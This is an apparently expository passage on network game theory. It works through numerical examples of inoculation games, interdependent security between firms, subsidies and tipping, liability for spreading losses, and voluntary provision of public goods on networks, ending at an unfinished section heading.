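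Because players can pay at both ends, contributions can also support too much protection. If the components have 35 nodes, 71 players have a reason to pay for each protected node. An equal share is about 0.0141, just below the unprotected payers' ceiling of 0.0144. Contributions can then support about 277 protected nodes, at a social cost roughly 5% above the optimum. Components can't get much smaller, because if they all had 34 nodes, the ceilings would add up to about 0.98, less than the price of protecting one node.

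With a single action, contributions paid only for what was worth its cost. Each of the 277 protected nodes here is also worth its cost, because removing its protection would cost the players more in infections than it would save. But the arrangement as a whole is wasteful, since fewer protected nodes, spaced further apart, would protect the network more cheaply. To reach that arrangement, many players would have to change their actions at once.

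The advantage of contributions grows with the size of the ring. In the own-pay game, the threshold rises in proportion to n, so the number of protected nodes stays below 2L/C, which is 8 here, however large the ring is. Each player's risk therefore stays roughly the same, and the social cost grows in proportion to n. Collins shows that this is also true of mixed equilibria. The optimal social cost is about 2√(nLC), so it only doubles when n quadruples.

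Collins describes the result as an improvement by a factor of O(√n). This notation sets only an upper limit, but his proof shows that the improvement is of order √n. The bound of DiCicco and colleagues implies that it couldn't be of higher order on a ring, where Δ is 2. The improvement can be larger on other networks. When C is 5 and L is 1, contributions improve the best equilibrium of a large star by a factor of about n/6.

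### The old equilibria survive

Contributions left the star's bad equilibrium in place, and they do the same on every network. The following proof is not from a published paper. Take any pure equilibrium of the own-pay game, and let every protected player pay C for their own node while nobody pays for anyone else. No player's cost is more than C, because protected players pay C and unprotected players would buy protection if they expected to lose more than C.

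Suppose one player changes their contributions. If they pay in full for any node, their own or another, they spend at least C, so they can't end up better off. A smaller contribution to an unprotected node doesn't protect it, because nobody else is contributing to it. Finally, the player could contribute nothing, but that was already an option in the own-pay game and they didn't gain by it. No change makes the player better off, so the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium.

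Contributions can therefore improve the best equilibrium but never the worst. On the ring, the outcome that costs 9,996 is still an equilibrium. The proof also shows that the contribution game always has at least one pure equilibrium, since the own-pay game always has one. The connection game of Anshelevich and colleagues may have none.

The proof depends on protection costing the same for every node. It doesn't require the players' losses to be equal, because a player whose cost is already at most C has no reason to spend C on somebody else, however much an infection would cost either of them. It also doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

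The result can fail when prices are unequal. Suppose Ana and Ben are alone on the network again. Protection costs 10 for Ana's computer and 2 for Ben's, and an infection would cost Ana 12 and Ben 1. In the own-pay game, Ana protects her own computer and Ben goes without, for a social cost of 10.50. With contributions, Ana would rather pay 2 to protect Ben's computer and accept a one in two chance of losing 12, for an expected total of 8. The old equilibrium disappears, and the social cost also falls to 8. Kumar and colleagues prove that the own-pay game still has a pure equilibrium when prices and losses differ between players, but it may stop being an equilibrium when players can contribute to one another's protection.

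### Why agreement alone is not enough

*Pay or Play* (Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies games in which each player chooses between a fixed cost and a risk that grows as more players take it. In any pure equilibrium of such a game, no group can switch together to other pure strategies in a way that benefits every member. The own-pay game is of this kind, so the 9,993 unprotected players on the ring could not agree on such a switch, even though each runs a 14% risk of infection.

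An unprotected player won't join the group, because they would have to pay C, and their current expected loss is at most C. So the group could only consist of protected players who all give up their protection. But fewer unprotected nodes mean a lower risk, so if several of these players gained by switching together, one of them would gain even more by switching alone and would already have done so.

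The best own-pay equilibrium on the ring is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other choice of protected nodes would make one player better off without making another worse off. Moving from 7 protected nodes to 200 would reduce the social cost by more than 90%, but at least 193 players would pay 1 for protection when their expected loss had been only about 0.57. Oren and colleagues prove that every inoculation game has an equilibrium that is Pareto efficient in this sense.

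If players can contribute to one another's protection, three of them can split a component of 1,428 nodes in half. The player in the middle pays 0.50 for their own protection instead of expecting to lose 0.57, and two others add 0.25 each. The total cost of each of these two falls from about 0.57 to 0.54, and the remaining 1,425 players see their risk halve for free. The old equilibrium survives only because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone.

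### Players who care about their neighbours

Players might also protect themselves because they care what happens to others. Meier and colleagues give each player a friendship factor F between 0 and 1. When deciding whether to buy protection, a player considers their own cost plus F times the costs of their direct neighbours. The social cost still counts only what players actually pay and lose.

Unlike contributions, friendship can remove bad equilibria. In the star with 100 nodes, C = 5 and L = 1, the centre's protection saves the centre 1 and the leaves 98.01 in total. The centre will buy it if 1 + 98.01F exceeds 5, so F only needs to be above about 0.041. Above this level, the outcome in which nobody buys protection stops being an equilibrium, and the only pure equilibrium left is the optimum.

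Meier and colleagues prove that when C is at most L, the worst equilibrium with friendship never costs more than the worst one without it. The improvement can be of order n in a star, but in a complete graph, where every node links to every other, the worst equilibrium without friendship costs at most 4/3 as much as the worst one with it.

Friendship helps much less on the ring. In the optimum, each protected node benefits 98 unprotected players, but only two of them are its neighbours. Even if players care about their neighbours as much as themselves, Meier and colleagues' equilibrium condition allows at most 15 protected nodes. The lowest-cost equilibrium then costs about 2,674, compared with 392 when players can contribute. Contributions work better here because they can come from everyone whose risk would rise without the protection, including players many links away.

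Meier and colleagues also show that the worst equilibrium can get worse as friendship, F, increases. Take a star with 100 nodes, where L is 100 and C is 3.25. Without friendship, the worst equilibrium leaves the centre and two leaves unprotected while the other 97 leaves buy protection, at a total cost of 324.25. If F is 1/8, the centre cares enough about those two leaves to protect itself, and the only equilibrium is the optimum, which costs 102.25. If F is 3/4, one of the two leaves would also buy protection to reduce the centre's risk. With only one unprotected neighbour left, the centre can then go without protection, and this equilibrium costs 322.50. The problem doesn't arise in a second version of their model, where the weight on each friend shrinks as the number of friends grows.

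Chen and colleagues consider a broader kind of altruism, in which players give some weight β to the cost to society. The game may then have no equilibrium, and when it has one, the price of anarchy can still be of order n. The guarantee is better if an authority first suggests whom to vaccinate and those people may then opt out. The resulting cost is at most 1/β times the optimum, so if players give society's cost a tenth of the weight they give their own, the outcome is at most ten times as costly as the optimum.

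## Security against risks that pass between players

In the inoculation game, protection made a player immune, so a protected player had no reason to pay for anyone else's protection. Many real security measures protect only partially. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags from connecting flights. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, note that every airline except El Al loaded these without checking them again. They model this problem as a game between firms that can stop losses that start on their own premises but not those that arrive from elsewhere.

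Two identical firms each face a possible loss of L. A loss starts at an unprotected firm with probability p, and the firm also passes a loss on to the other with probability q. Protection costs c and prevents both, but it doesn't stop a loss coming from the other firm. Each firm can suffer the loss only once. If L is 1,000, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and c is 190, the expected costs are as follows, with firm 1's listed first.

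| | Firm 2 protects | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 protects** | 190, 190 | 290, 200 |
| **Firm 1 does not** | 200, 290 | 280, 280 |

With no protection, each firm expects to lose 200 from its own risk and 80 from the other's. The second figure is 80 rather than 100 because a transferred loss matters only in the 80% of cases where the firm hasn't already suffered its own loss.

If the other firm protects itself, a firm's own protection saves it pL, or 200. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only pL(1 − q), or 180, because there is a one in ten chance that the firm would be hit through the other firm anyway. Both firms protecting is therefore an equilibrium if the cost of protection, c, is below pL, and neither protecting is an equilibrium if c is above pL(1 − q). Both outcomes are equilibria when c is between 180 and 200. At c = 190, the two firms' total cost is 380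 if both protect and 560 if neither does.

Here, protection becomes more valuable as others acquire it, whereas in the inoculation game it became less valuable. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) compares the two kinds of protection on large random networks. With strong protection, which makes its owner immune, the incentive to invest falls as more agents do so, and only one level of investment is stable. The paper's formula for weak protection, which leaves the risk of contagion unchanged, implies that the incentive rises with the number of investors.

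### Paying the other firm to protect

When c is 190, firm 1 can escape the bad equilibrium by committing to pay firm 2 slightly more than 10 if firm 2 protects. If firm 1 stays unprotected, the payment lowers firm 2's cost with protection from 290 to just under the 280 it would face without protection, so firm 2 prefers to protect. If firm 1 protects, firm 2 prefers to protect even without the payment. Firm 2 will therefore protect whatever firm 1 does, and firm 1's best response is to protect too. Firm 1's total cost is then about 200 instead of 280, and firm 2's is about 180.

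Simultaneous contributions don't have this effect. If nobody is contributing, firm 1 gains nothing by offering 10 towards firm 2's protection, because firm 2 isn't paying the other 180. Doing nothing costs firm 1 280, compared with 390 if it pays the full 190 for firm 2 alone and 380 if it protects both firms, so "none protect" remains an equilibrium. The payment works only if firm 2 learns of it before deciding and can rely on receiving it, since firm 1 would prefer to keep the money once firm 2 had protected itself.

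Firm 1 has an even cheaper option if it can install its own protection first, visibly and irreversibly. Firm 2 then follows, because protecting itself costs 190 and not doing so costs 200, and firm 1 pays only 190. But moving first fails if protection costs firm 2 210, because firm 2 then won't protect itself even when firm 1 has. A commitment by firm 1 to pay slightly over 30 toward firm 2's protection still works, because it makes protection the better choice for firm 2 whether or not firm 1 protects itself. Firm 1's total is then about 220.

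Simultaneous contributions don't remove the bad equilibrium here, but they can create a good one where there was none. Suppose protection costs 210 per firm. The own-pay game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither firm protects itself, though both would be better off if both did. With free contributions, each firm can pay 150 towards its own protection and 60 towards the other's. Withdrawing the 150 would add 200 to its expected loss, withdrawing the 60 would add 100, and withdrawing both would add 280, so the firm would lose more than it saved in each case. The same calculation shows that contributions can support protection for both firms at any price up to 280, which is also the highest price at which protecting both is worthwhile.

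If more of the risk comes from the other firm, contributions can remove the bad equilibrium. Let p be 0.1, q be 0.2 and c be 150. Without protection, each firm again expects to lose 280. Protecting itself would raise its expected cost to 350, but buying protection for the other firm would lower it to 250. "None protect" is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only pure equilibrium outcome is that both firms have protection. Each could, for example, pay the whole of the other's bill. Contributions can't remove the bad equilibrium in the inoculation game when protection costs the same for everyone.

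### Tipping a larger group

Kunreuther and Heal extend the model to n identical firms and show that in every pure equilibrium, either all of them protect or none do. If only some protected, an unprotected firm would have more protected firms around it than a protected firm does, so it would have an even stronger reason to protect.

The effect of n on the range with two equilibria depends on how losses spread. A bomb in a transferred bag can destroy only one plane, so each unprotected airline exposes each of the others to a risk of q/(n − 1). With the original values of p and q, the lower end of the range stays between 180 and 181 however many airlines there are. A computer virus can spread from one unprotected machine to all the others, so the lower end falls to about 77 with ten computers and about 1 with fifty. An owner surrounded by 49 unprotected machines would then refuse to pay even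 2 for protection against a direct risk that costs 200 on average, because the loss would almost certainly come from another machine.

Tipping occurs when protection by some players makes it worthwhile for others. Suppose there are ten airlines and c is 190. An airline will protect if at least five of the other nine do. Once five airlines protect, the remaining five will follow without being paid.

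An outsider could bring this about by offering all ten airlines slightly more than 9.13 each, or about 91 in total, but it is cheaper to offer decreasing amounts to only five. The first needs 9.13 to protect itself if it expects no other airline to do so. The second knows that the first will accept, so it needs only 7.10, and the next three need 5.05, 2.97 and 0.87. These payments total about 25 and reduce the airlines' total cost from about 2,765 to 1,900. One airline could even pay five others itself. Its own cost would fall from about 277 to 215, though each of the other nine would gain more.

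In *You Only Die Once* (2003), Heal and Kunreuther give conditions for tipping when the players differ, and for cascades, in which those who follow cause others to follow. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they prove that the smallest group able to tip an equilibrium is also the cheapest to use.

Players can also reach the good equilibrium without payments. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that would make an airline protect when no other airline does. With ten airlines and c at 190, this fine is 9.13, the same as the largest subsidy, but no airline has to pay it because they all protect. (Their manuscript gives the price above which a fine is needed as 80.9, a slip for 180.9.) They also suggest that airlines with screening could refuse bags from those without it.

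### Short-sighted and error-prone players

Players may also differ in how much they care about the future. *Myopic Agents and Interdependent Security Risks* (Bier and Gupta, 2005) models attacks that arrive at random over time. If one firm is unprotected, the other can only postpone its own loss by protecting itself, so the value of that protection depends on its discount rate, the annual rate at which it marks down future costs.

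If attacks reach a firm at an average rate of a per year and its discount rate is r, the present value of a loss L is La/(a + r). Suppose L is 1,000, each firm is attacked directly once every ten years on average, and half of these attacks spread to the other firm. Protecting itself reduces a firm's attack rate from 0.1 to zero if the other firm is protected, and from 0.15 to 0.05 if it is not. The table shows what protection is worth in each case and what a firm does if protection costs 250.

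| Discount rate | Value if the other protects | Value if the other does not | Choice at a cost of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 909 | 104 | Protects only if the other does |
| 10% | 500 | 267 | Always protects |
| 25% | 286 | 208 | Protects only if the other does |
| 50% | 167 | 140 | Never protects |

A firm with a discount rate of 50% can therefore stop a firm with a rate of 25% from protecting itself. It can also stop a very patient firm with a rate of 1%, for which a loss in twenty years is nearly as bad as a loss today. The firm with a rate of 10% protects itself whatever the 50% firm does.

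Zhuang and Bier (2005), in *Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game*, ask who should get free protection from a third party such as a government. In one of their examples, five firms differ in how many others must be protected before they will protect themselves. The first firm needs one other, the second needs two, the third needs three and the fourth needs all four. The fifth will never protect itself. If the fifth firm gets free protection, the first follows, then the second, and so on until all five are protected. If the first firm gets it instead, nobody follows. The best recipient is therefore the firm least likely to protect itself. *Subsidies in interdependent security with heterogeneous discount rates* (2007) also studies how to target subsidies so that other players follow.

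Zhuang and Bier then suppose that the players are identical but may neglect protection by mistake. In the game with ten airlines, the good equilibrium survives up to four mistakes. If each airline independently has a 30% chance of making a mistake, the equilibrium survives about 85% of the time. Free protection for three airlines raises that probability to 97%, and free protection for five makes survival certain. In their own numerical example, with 2,000 players, free protection for 800 is enough to make everybody else want to protect. *Impacts of subsidized security on stability and total social costs* (2010) likewise finds that subsidies to error-prone players can make the good equilibrium more stable and reduce total social cost.

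The subsidy in these models comes from outside the game, so the models show how much it can achieve but not whether the players would fund it themselves.

### Paying to weaken links

The models so far treat protection as all or nothing. When players can choose how much to spend, they may respond to one another's protection by spending less. In *Who Should Pay for Interdependent Risk?*, each airport's security spending also benefits the airports connected to it. If two airports would each spend 30 in isolation, and half of each one's spending also counts as protection for the other, they each spend 20 in equilibrium, and the probability of a successful attack is the same as in isolation.

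Investment is also divisible in Bouveret and Mandel's contagion model. Each agent may be infected at the start, infection spreads along links in proportion to their contagiousness, and nobody recovers. Since everyone on a connected network eventually becomes infected, agents can only try to stay healthy until a target date, such as the expected arrival of a treatment. To do so, they pay ρ for each unit by which they reduce a link's contagiousness.

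Agent i's gain from slightly weakening the link between k and l is

δ<sub>i</sub>(C<sub>ik</sub>x<sub>l</sub> + C<sub>il</sub>x<sub>k</sub>),

where δ<sub>i</sub> is the weight i places on avoiding infection, and x<sub>k</sub> and x<sub>l</sub> are the probabilities that k and l are infected at the start. C<sub>ik</sub> measures how easily infection travels from k to i, counting every route between them. A country may therefore have good reason to pay for a distant link if it connects an infected region to a travel hub.

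The equilibrium conditions are the same whether only k and l can pay to weaken their link, as in the local game, or anyone can, as in the global game:

- If the largest gain among those allowed to pay is above ρ, they remove the link completely.
- If it is below ρ, nobody invests in the link.
- In between, they weaken the link until the largest gain equals ρ.

Both games have the same social optimum, which follows the same pattern but uses the sum of everyone's gains instead of the largest one. Suppose a unit costs 10 and ten agents would each gain 4 from it. Nobody buys the unit in either game, although it is worth 40 to them in total. If the action were indivisible, each contributor could be pivotal, but here withholding a contribution only makes the reduction slightly smaller. Letting outsiders pay to weaken a link therefore brings in whoever gains most from weakening it, but it doesn't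 add the gains together.

This gap between the largest gain and the sum helps to explain Bouveret and Mandel's main result, that the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of agents. On a complete network of identical agents, the global game doesn't help, because the two agents at the ends of a link gain the most from weakening it. The local and global games therefore have the same symmetric equilibrium. For other networks, Bouveret and Mandel compare the two games by a "price of autarky", the ratio between welfare at a global equilibrium and at a local one. They also give conditions under which moving to the global game makes some agents better off and none worse off.

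They also state that both games always have an equilibrium. Their argument requires each agent's payoff to be concave in its investments, but in the global game it may not be. On a line of three agents, the risk that one end poses to the other depends on the product of the two links' contagiousness, and a product is not convex. The conditions above must still hold at any equilibrium of the global game, but investments that meet them may not form an equilibrium.

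### Dividing a group's security bill

In the games so far, each player decides separately what to pay. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, ask whether a network of firms could agree on how to divide its security costs. In their model, a firm can remove the risk from its own operations and can also secure the links through which its partners' risks reach it. For example, a food retailer can test what its suppliers deliver or help pay to improve their standards. A firm that remains exposed to either kind of risk expects a penalty.

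Suppose firms A, B and C all supply one another. It costs A and B 50 each to clean up their operations, and it costs C 220. Inspecting deliveries from one partner costs 30, and the expected penalty is 200. A firm outside a group can't see what the group's members do, and they can't see what it does, so each inspects the other's deliveries. The lowest possible bills are then as follows.

| Group | Lowest total bill |
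|---|---|
| A or B alone | 110 |
| C alone | 200 |
| A and B | 160 |
| C with either A or B | 310 |
| All three | 320 |

C won't pay 220 to avoid a penalty of 200, but its clean-up saves A and B an inspection each. If A and B pay 60 each and C pays 200, no firm or pair could do better on its own, so this division is in the core.

The core is never empty when outsiders are treated as unsafe in this way. Given the cheapest plans for any two overlapping groups, the groups' union can secure every firm that either plan secures, and their overlap can secure every firm that both plans secure. Together, these two new plans have the same total clean-up costs and penalties as the original two, and their total inspection costs are no higher. A new member therefore adds no more to a large group's bill than to that of a smaller group within it. For example, B adds 50 to A's bill but only 10 to the joint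 bill of A and C. This makes the game convex when measured in savings, and Lloyd Shapley proved that every convex game has a non-empty core.

This shows that some division of the bill would be acceptable to every group, but not that firms would pay their shares voluntarily. The argument assumes a firm that leaves must protect itself against everyone else. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that cooperation can break down when costs and actions are public, because a firm can then leave and still benefit from the protection it sees others buying.

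That happens in the example. If B leaves but keeps its own operations clean, A and C no longer need to inspect its deliveries. Cleaning up C is still worthwhile for them because it lowers their joint bill from 280 to 270. B then pays only 50. A could leave in the same way, and C can always accept the penalty of 200. A and B will therefore each agree to pay at most 50, and C at most 200. These limits add up to 300, which is less than the full bill of 320.

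But voluntary contributions can still fund C's clean-up in the same example. Suppose A and B each offer 15 towards it and C pays 190. If B withdraws its 15, the clean-up doesn't happen and B needs an inspection costing 30, so B keeps paying. In the cooperative game, A and C would instead agree on a new plan and clean up C without B's help.

In practice, firms may be able to make agreements only with their direct partners, so Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan also propose a division of costs that needs only such agreements. This division doesn't always exist. When all firms have the same costs, dense clusters of connected firms rule it out.

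### Liability for losses that spread

A rule can also assign losses after they occur. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that a firm liable for the damage it passes on would protect whenever c is below (p + q)L, which is 300 in the two-firm example. But it can be hard to prove where a loss came from. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, investigators took many months to trace the bag that held the bomb back to Malta, where its journey had started.

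*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that make this less of a problem. In the model, a shock forces a firm to cancel one of its contracts. The other firm in that contract must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the chain reaches an end consumer. Each firm chooses which contract to cancel, and the rules are meant to make the chain with the lowest total loss the equilibrium.

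If each firm pays only for the loss it causes directly, the outcome can be very inefficient. Suppose a firm can either cancel a contract with a consumer, causing a loss of 1.1, or cancel one with another firm, starting a chain of ten losses of 1 each. It cancels the contract with the other firm because it then pays 1 instead of 1.1, even though the total loss is 10. Since the chain could be any length, there is no limit to the inefficiency.

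Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that four requirements together leave only rules that charge each firm a fixed share of the total loss:

- The equilibrium chains are exactly the cheapest ones.
- Liability depends only on losses that actually occur.
- No firm can change its choice in a way that makes any pair of firms better off.
- Multiplying all losses by the same number multiplies all payments by that number.

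The shares may depend on the network but not on the losses. If the first firm's share is 20%, it pays 0.22 after the cheap cancellation and 2 after the expensive chain, so it chooses the cancellation. Nobody needs to establish which firm caused which part of the loss. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest basing each firm's share on how many of the possible chains it belongs to. Firms outside the actual chain then pay too, which spreads the loss over more firms.

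The result applies only to choices that cost the chooser nothing apart from the liability, and protection has its own cost. If the two firms in the original example shared all losses equally but still paid 190 each for their own protection, neither would protect. When both have protection, giving it up would save a firm 190 and raise the total expected loss by 300, of which that firm would pay only 150. Sharing only the losses would therefore eliminate the good equilibrium. If the firms also shared the cost of protection equally, each would pay half of the social cost, which would be 190 if both had protection, 245 if one did and 280 if neither did. Each would then protect, whatever the other did.

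## Public goods provided for neighbours

A farmer who tries a new seed variety learns something neighbouring farmers can use. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, note that farmers whose neighbours are experimenting are less likely to experiment themselves. Unlike installing antivirus software, this effort is divisible, since a farmer can plant one test plot or ten. Players who pay for a neighbour's effort therefore have to decide how much to buy.

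The standard model comes from Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*. Each player i chooses an effort x<sub>i</sub>, which costs κ per unit, and benefits equally from its own effort and from that of its direct neighbours. Its payoff is

b(x<sub>i</sub> + neighbours' total effort) − κx<sub>i</sub>,

where each extra unit adds less to the benefit b than the one before. Let x* be the total at which one more unit would be worth exactly κ. A player whose neighbours provide less than x* makes up the difference, and a player whose neighbours provide at least x* does nothing. The best response is therefore x* minus the neighbours' total effort, or zero if that is negative.

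### Providers and free riders

Every network has at least one equilibrium in which some players provide x* and the rest provide nothing. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, describe these specialised equilibria using maximal independent sets. A set of players is independent if no two of them are linked, and maximal if every player outside it is linked to someone inside.

Suppose the members of such a set each provide x* and nobody else provides anything. No member has a neighbour who provides, so x* is each member's best response. Everyone else has at least one neighbour who provides x*, so their best response is zero. Conversely, suppose everyone provides either x* or nothing in equilibrium. Then two providers can't be neighbours, because either would do better by providing nothing, and every non-provider must have a neighbour who provides.

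In a star of five players, suppose effort costs 1 per unit and a player with access to x units gets a benefit of 2√x. The marginal benefit, 1/√x, equals the marginal cost when x is 1, so x* = 1. The star has two maximal independent sets, the centre alone and the four leaves, and therefore two specialised equilibria. In *Netflix Games*, Gerke, Gutin and colleagues (2019) use the same network for friends who share streaming accounts, where either the centre buys one account for everybody or each leaf buys one.

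If the centre provides 1, all five players get a benefit of 2, and the total net benefit is 10 − 1 = 9. If the leaves provide 1 each, they get 2 each and the centre, with access to four units, gets 4, so the total net benefit is 12 − 4 = 8. There are no other equilibria, because if the centre provided an amount c between 0 and 1, each leaf would add 1 − c, and the centre would then do best to provide less than c.

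The better equilibrium, in which the centre provides the good, is more fragile. If the centre's effort falls to 0.99, each leaf adds 0.01, so the centre lowers its effort to 0.96. Each leaf then provides 0.04, the centre falls to 0.84, and after a few more rounds the leaves provide everything. The equilibrium in which the leaves provide the good recovers from a similar fall in effort, because the centre still receives more than it needs and continues to provide nothing.

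### Why free contributions stop at one unit

Players can now also pay for one another's effort, at the same price of 1 per unit. The calculations below are worked examples, not results from a published paper.

Effort at the centre benefits all five players, so x units there produce a total net benefit of 10√x − x. This is highest at x = 25, where it equals 25, almost three times the total in the better equilibrium. But voluntary contributions to the centre stop at x = 1, where a little more effort is worth 5 per unit to the group but only 1 per unit to each player. Whoever buys more must pay the full price of 1 per unit, and beyond x = 1 each player's benefit falls below that price, so nobody does. The players can split the cost of the one unit in any way, for example by paying 0.20 each.

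An agreement to pay 5 each for 25 units would not hold either. A player who withdrew would still have access to the other 20 units, which would not be the case with an indivisible action. They would save 5, while their benefit would fall only from 10 to about 8.94, a loss of about 1.06.

A cost-sharing rule fixed in advance can solve the problem. Under one such rule, any player may order units at the centre, and each of the five pays one fifth of the price of every unit ordered. An extra unit costs each player 0.20, which equals its value to that player, 1/√x, when the total x is 25. If the total were lower, any player would order more, and if it were higher, anyone who had placed an order would reduce it. All five therefore want 25 units, and each ends up with a net benefit of 10 − 5 = 5. The rule works because a player who orders a unit can rely on the other four to pay their shares.

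### Moving effort to a better place

Free contributions don't increase the amount any one payer wants, but they can change where the effort takes place, which can matter when the network gains a link. Bramoullé and Kranton find that a new link gives players access to more of the good but reduces their incentive to contribute, so it can lower total welfare.

In two separate stars like the one above, with each centre providing one unit, the total net benefit is 18. If a link joins the two centres, they can no longer both provide in equilibrium, because each would rather rely on the other. In the best own-pay equilibrium, one centre provides and so do the four leaves of the other star. This takes five units of effort instead of two, and the total net benefit falls to about 17.5.

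If players can pay for one another's effort, the four leaves of each star can each pay 0.25 towards one unit of effort at their centre. Each leaf then has access to one unit and wants neither more nor less, while each centre has access to two units and pays nothing. This is an equilibrium with a total net benefit of about 19.7, so the new link, which reduced the total without contributions, now increases it. The highest possible total is about 58.6, with roughly 29 units of effort at each centre. The old equilibria also remain, because a player gets the same benefit from a unit whether it pays for its own effort or a neighbour's.

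### Gifts of money between contributors

A player who wants a neighbour to do more could also give them money. In the payoff above, extra income has no effect on effort, because a player's best response depends only on the price of effort and on what the neighbours do. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, shows that gifts between contributors can have no effect even when richer people want more of the good.

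Suppose that Ana and Ben have $12 each and both benefit from everything that either gives to a public good. Each wants their private spending to equal the total public good. In equilibrium, they give $4 each and keep $8 each, and the public good totals $8. If Ana then hands Ben $3, she gives $1 and he gives $7. The public good still totals $8, and each still keeps $8. If a government instead taxed them $3 each and spent the $6 on the public good, they would cut their own gifts to $1 each, again leaving the total at $8.

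Warr's proof allows people to have different tastes. Each contributor divides their money so that the last dollar of private spending is worth as much to them as the last dollar spent on the public good. Their private spending therefore depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up everyone's budgets gives one equation, in which total income equals total private spending plus the cost of the public good. This equation determines the amount of the public good, which therefore depends on total income but not on how that income is divided.

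Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, study a more general model with a unique equilibrium, and find that a small redistribution among contributors doesn't change the amount provided. The result is known as neutrality. Warr's version has three conditions:

- People contribute voluntarily to only one public good.
- Everyone who gains or loses money was already contributing to it.
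- Nobody loses more than they were contributing.

If Ana gives Ben $6 instead of $3, the last condition fails, because she was contributing only $4 to the public good. She now contributes nothing and Ben contributes $9, so the public good rises from $8 to $9.

### When neutrality fails on a network

In Warr's model, everyone benefits from every contribution. *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) studies the case where people benefit only from their own contributions and those of their direct neighbours.

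In the earlier line, Ben is linked to Ana and Cara, who aren't linked to each other. Ben has $28, the other two have $20 each, and their tastes are the same as before. In equilibrium, Ben contributes $8 and Ana and Cara contribute $6 each. Ben then gives Ana $2.

If Ben contributed $2 less and Ana $2 more, both would be back where they started. But Cara, who benefits only from Ben's contribution and her own, would have $2 less of the public good. So she raises her contribution, which lets Ben cut his further, and Ana responds to that cut.

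| | Contribution before | Contribution after | Private spending before | Private spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 6 | 8.50 | 14 | 13.50 |
| **Ben** | 8 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| **Cara** | 6 | 7.50 | 14 | 12.50 |

All three want as much public good as private spending, so the last two columns also show how much of the public good each enjoys. Ben's gift to Ana left him better off and her worse off. Total contributions rose from $20 to $21.

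Allouch proves that a small transfer is neutral exactly when it takes place only between contributors and the gains and losses cancel out in every player's neighbourhood, which includes the player. Ben's gift fails this test because Cara's neighbourhood loses $2. For every small transfer among a group of contributors to be neutral, the group's members must all be linked to one another and have the same neighbours outside the group. Total contributions can stay the same under weaker conditions. Every small transfer among contributors leaves the total unchanged exactly when all the contributors are linked to one another.

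These results assume that each person would spend a large enough share of any extra income on the public good, though not all of it. The minimum share depends on the network and is about 29% on the line of three, so the 50% in the example guarantees a unique and stable equilibrium.

If Ana and Cara were also linked, each person would benefit from everyone's contributions, as in Warr's model. Total contributions would be $17, and Ben's $2 gift would change neither that total nor anyone's private spending. Few real networks are so tightly connected. Allouch suggests this may help explain why researchers have found that each dollar of public spending displaces significantly less than a dollar of private giving.

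### Subsidies that lower the price

Unlike an unconditional gift, a subsidy reduces the price of an additional unit of effort. If the centre of the five-player star paid only 0.20 per unit and someone else were bound to pay the other 0.80, the centre would choose 25 units by itself. The rule that charged every player a fifth of the cost of each unit has the same effect, because the other four players subsidise 80% of any unit a player orders.

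A subsidy doesn't lower the effective price if its funding would otherwise have bought the same good. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give an example in which a government taxes households, subsidises their gifts to a public good and spends the rest of the revenue on that good. With a 50% subsidy, a $1 gift costs the household 50 cents but reduces the government's own spending on the good by 50 cents. The household has therefore paid 50 cents to increase the total by 50 cents, the same price as without the subsidy. Households that understand the government's budget will adjust their gifts so that the total amount of the good doesn't change.

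According to the notes, neutrality also fails when people enjoy giving for its own sake or value their own contributions more than other people's. Ana's $3 gift to Ben would then change more than who pays.

### Personalised prices

An equal charge worked on the star because all five players valued the good equally. Suppose instead that one player values it four times as much as each of the others, with a benefit of 8√x. At the equal charge of 0.20 per unit, this player would want 400 units and the others still 25. The efficient amount is 64 units, which all five would choose if the player with the high value paid half the price of each unit and the others paid an eighth each. Economists call these personalised charges Lindahl prices. They add up to the full price of a unit, and each equals the value that the player paying it places on the last unit.

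The economists Matthew Elliott and Benjamin Golub apply this idea to networks in which every player's effort can benefit others. As Naghizadeh and Liu explain, Elliott and Golub start from a matrix of benefits, in which the entry B<sub>ij</sub> is the value to player i of a little more effort by player j, measured in units of i's own effort. If an extra hour of Ben's work is worth half an hour of Ana's own work to her, Ana's entry for Ben is 0.5.

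At Lindahl prices, each player pays for others' effort at these rates and earns credit for its own. Since everyone's payments must match their earnings, player i's effort satisfies

x<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>i2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + B<sub>in</sub>x<sub>n</sub>,

where the sum leaves out player i. This is the definition of eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives a node a high score if it has strong links to other nodes with high scores. The efforts are therefore the players' centralities in the network of marginal benefits.

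Suppose Ben works four hours and Ana and Cara work two hours each. An extra hour of Ben's work is worth half an hour to each of them, and an extra hour from either of them is worth a full hour to him. Ana and Cara each owe 0.5 × 4 = 2 hours for Ben's work, and Ben owes 2 + 2 = 4 hours for theirs, so each player works exactly the hours they owe. For each hour he works, Ben gets half an hour from each of them, or one hour in total. He is the most central player and does the most work.

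The result describes an efficient outcome and the prices that support it, but someone still has to find out how much each player values the others' effort. Players have a reason to understate these values if they know that reporting higher ones will raise their prices.

### Charging neighbours for access

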